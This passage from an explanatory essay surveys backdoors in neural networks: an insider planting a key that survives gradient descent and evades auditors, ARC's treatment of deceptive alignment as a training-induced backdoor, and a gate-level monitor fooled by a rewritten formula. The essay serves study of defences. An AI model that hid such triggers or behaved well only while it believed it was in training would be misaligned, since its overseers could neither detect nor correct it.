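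The theorem does not cover a supplier who uses his key to craft the prompts themselves, or who states the rule in words.

The insider is the only one of the three to whom an existing impossibility proof applies. Kaneko explains why his theorem cannot cover an attacker who chooses the random numbers. If someone could efficiently compute the planted random numbers from labelled examples, those examples would be enough to learn a trigger rule that is supposed to be unlearnable. The random numbers must therefore contain information that the examples do not.

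A key planted in the Fourier features survives plain gradient descent on every layer if it alters only pixels that are black in every training image. An attacker who controls only the random numbers depends on the data happening to have such pixels. The insider, who also controls the data, can choose images that have them, such as scanned pages with inverted colours, whose margins are often black.

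An auditor with the data and the weights would see which pixels are always black, but not which pattern of those pixels is the key. If there are enough of these pixels, the earlier proof of undetectability still works.

This backdoor uses a very simple network, and weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would gradually destroy the planted half-integers. Still, it shows that an insider who combines two powers can do something that the two proofs, which each cover only one power, do not establish.

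The company can take away the insider's second power. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers generate the random numbers together through a coin-flipping protocol, which gives a truly random result as long as at least one server is honest. The insider would then be in much the same position as someone who supplies all the data.

### The training process as the adversary

A model might also behave as if it had a backdoor even though nobody attacked it. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system recognises it is in training and behaves well so that it can act differently later. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares this with a backdoor. A model that cooperates in all situations corresponds to the clean model, and the cue that training is over corresponds to the trigger. The training process takes the place of the attacker, since ordinary training would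 have produced the deceptive model.

In a talk in October 2024, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the main reason for comparing ordinary training to an attacker. Current methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, improve a model's average behaviour on the kinds of input it meets in training, but they give no good guarantee about its worst behaviour or about unfamiliar inputs. A defence that works against every attacker in a set would provide such a guarantee, because it would also work against any training process that produced a function one of those attackers could have produced. ARC also lets the attacker choose the original function and the distribution of inputs, because it may not be safe to assume much about either.

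ARC warns that an unconstrained attacker always wins, and that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Its own game requires the backdoor to work for a randomly drawn trigger. A deceptive model's trigger would not be random, because it would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was still in training. ARC would prefer to include this reasoning in the definition, but finds it hard to formalise.

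ARC argues that deceptive behaviour has to be rare to survive training. Suppose a network has a VC dimension of a billion and trains on 20 billion examples. If it misbehaved on one input in 100 million, this would happen about 200 times during training, and training would probably correct it. To survive, the behaviour would have to be much rarer than one input in a billion. For backdoors that rare, a defender with unlimited computing time can recognise the trigger with high probability.

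But that defender succeeds by relearning the function from random inputs, which rarely include the random trigger. If ordinary training led to deception, training another model might do so again. ARC also notes that regularisation, which favours simpler or more typical functions, may not help, because a deceptive way of reasoning could be simple and general.

Christiano and colleagues see more promise in "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function computes its answer on the suspicious input. Such a defence might notice the part of a model that concludes that training is over. They also give an example, which Thomas Read found, of how an obvious version can fail. Take a function that outputs 1 when the last two bits of a string are both 1. The backdoored function does the same but also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. For strings of four bits, one way to write it is

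$$\bigl((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3\bigr)\,x_3\;=\;x_1x_2x_3\vee x_4x_3,$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and multiplication means "and". The two functions differ only on the string 1110. With 100 bits, they would differ on one string in $2^{100}$. Yet in the longer form on the left, every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight when the string is random. A monitor that looked for unusual combinations at single gates would find nothing. The shorter form on the right exposes the trigger, because for long strings its first part almost never equals 1. A defender may therefore have to rewrite a function before looking for anything unusual in it.

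ARC also suggests using records of training. Hilton recommends examining the training data, and the model during training, to see when a backdoor enters.

Training records may help more against deceptive alignment than against a poisoner, because they would not contain the poisoner's own computations. If training alone produced the deception, everything that caused it happened in the company's own run. The company could in principle record all of it, but would have to find the relevant computation in an enormous record without knowing what it looked like.

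### Whether worst-case results carry over to trained networks

An impossibility proof needs only one function that defeats every test, and a hostile person who found such a function would use it however rare it was. Gradient descent does not search for functions that deceive auditors, so without a hostile person it matters how often training produces them, which the proofs do not establish. Concern about ordinary training therefore needs separate reasons to think that it tends to produce hidden behaviour, and ARC offers such reasons only as possibilities.

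ARC expects trained networks to be easier to analyse than the worst case. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a search for algorithms that use an explanation of a network's structure to estimate its average behaviour. ARC hopes only to match the accuracy of running the network on random inputs for networks in general, but it expects results substantially better than its worst-case bounds for trained networks.

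The best evidence on the other side comes from Bogdanov and colleagues, who argue that natural networks can have cryptographic properties that nobody designed. Even with a clean first layer, an auditor cannot feasibly find the pairs of inputs that produce almost identical outputs.

However, the hardness in this example comes from random numbers that training leaves unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues also observe that cryptography usually depends on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, which networks cannot easily express or learn from noisy data, and that small changes can destroy its security. Their result makes it more plausible that an ordinary network contains inputs that nobody can find, but it is much weaker evidence that gradient descent would create a harmful behaviour and hide it equally well.

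A conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* bears on whether a network's unusual properties always have a short explanation. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of $3n$ bits into a different string of the same length. Of the $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, a random circuit should turn about one in $2^n$ into an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. That makes about $2^n$ such inputs, or 1,024 for $n=10$. A circuit with none would be a striking coincidence. ARC conjectures that for every such circuit there is a short string giving the reason, which a single efficient program can check, and that for 99 per cent of random circuits the program would accept no string.

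If something similar held for trained networks, a company could hope to verify an explanation of why its model lacked a particular kind of hidden behaviour. But the conjecture is only that the short string exists, not that anyone can compute it from the circuit. The secret key in Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated construction is also short and would immediately expose the trigger, yet no efficient defender can obtain it from the obfuscated program alone.
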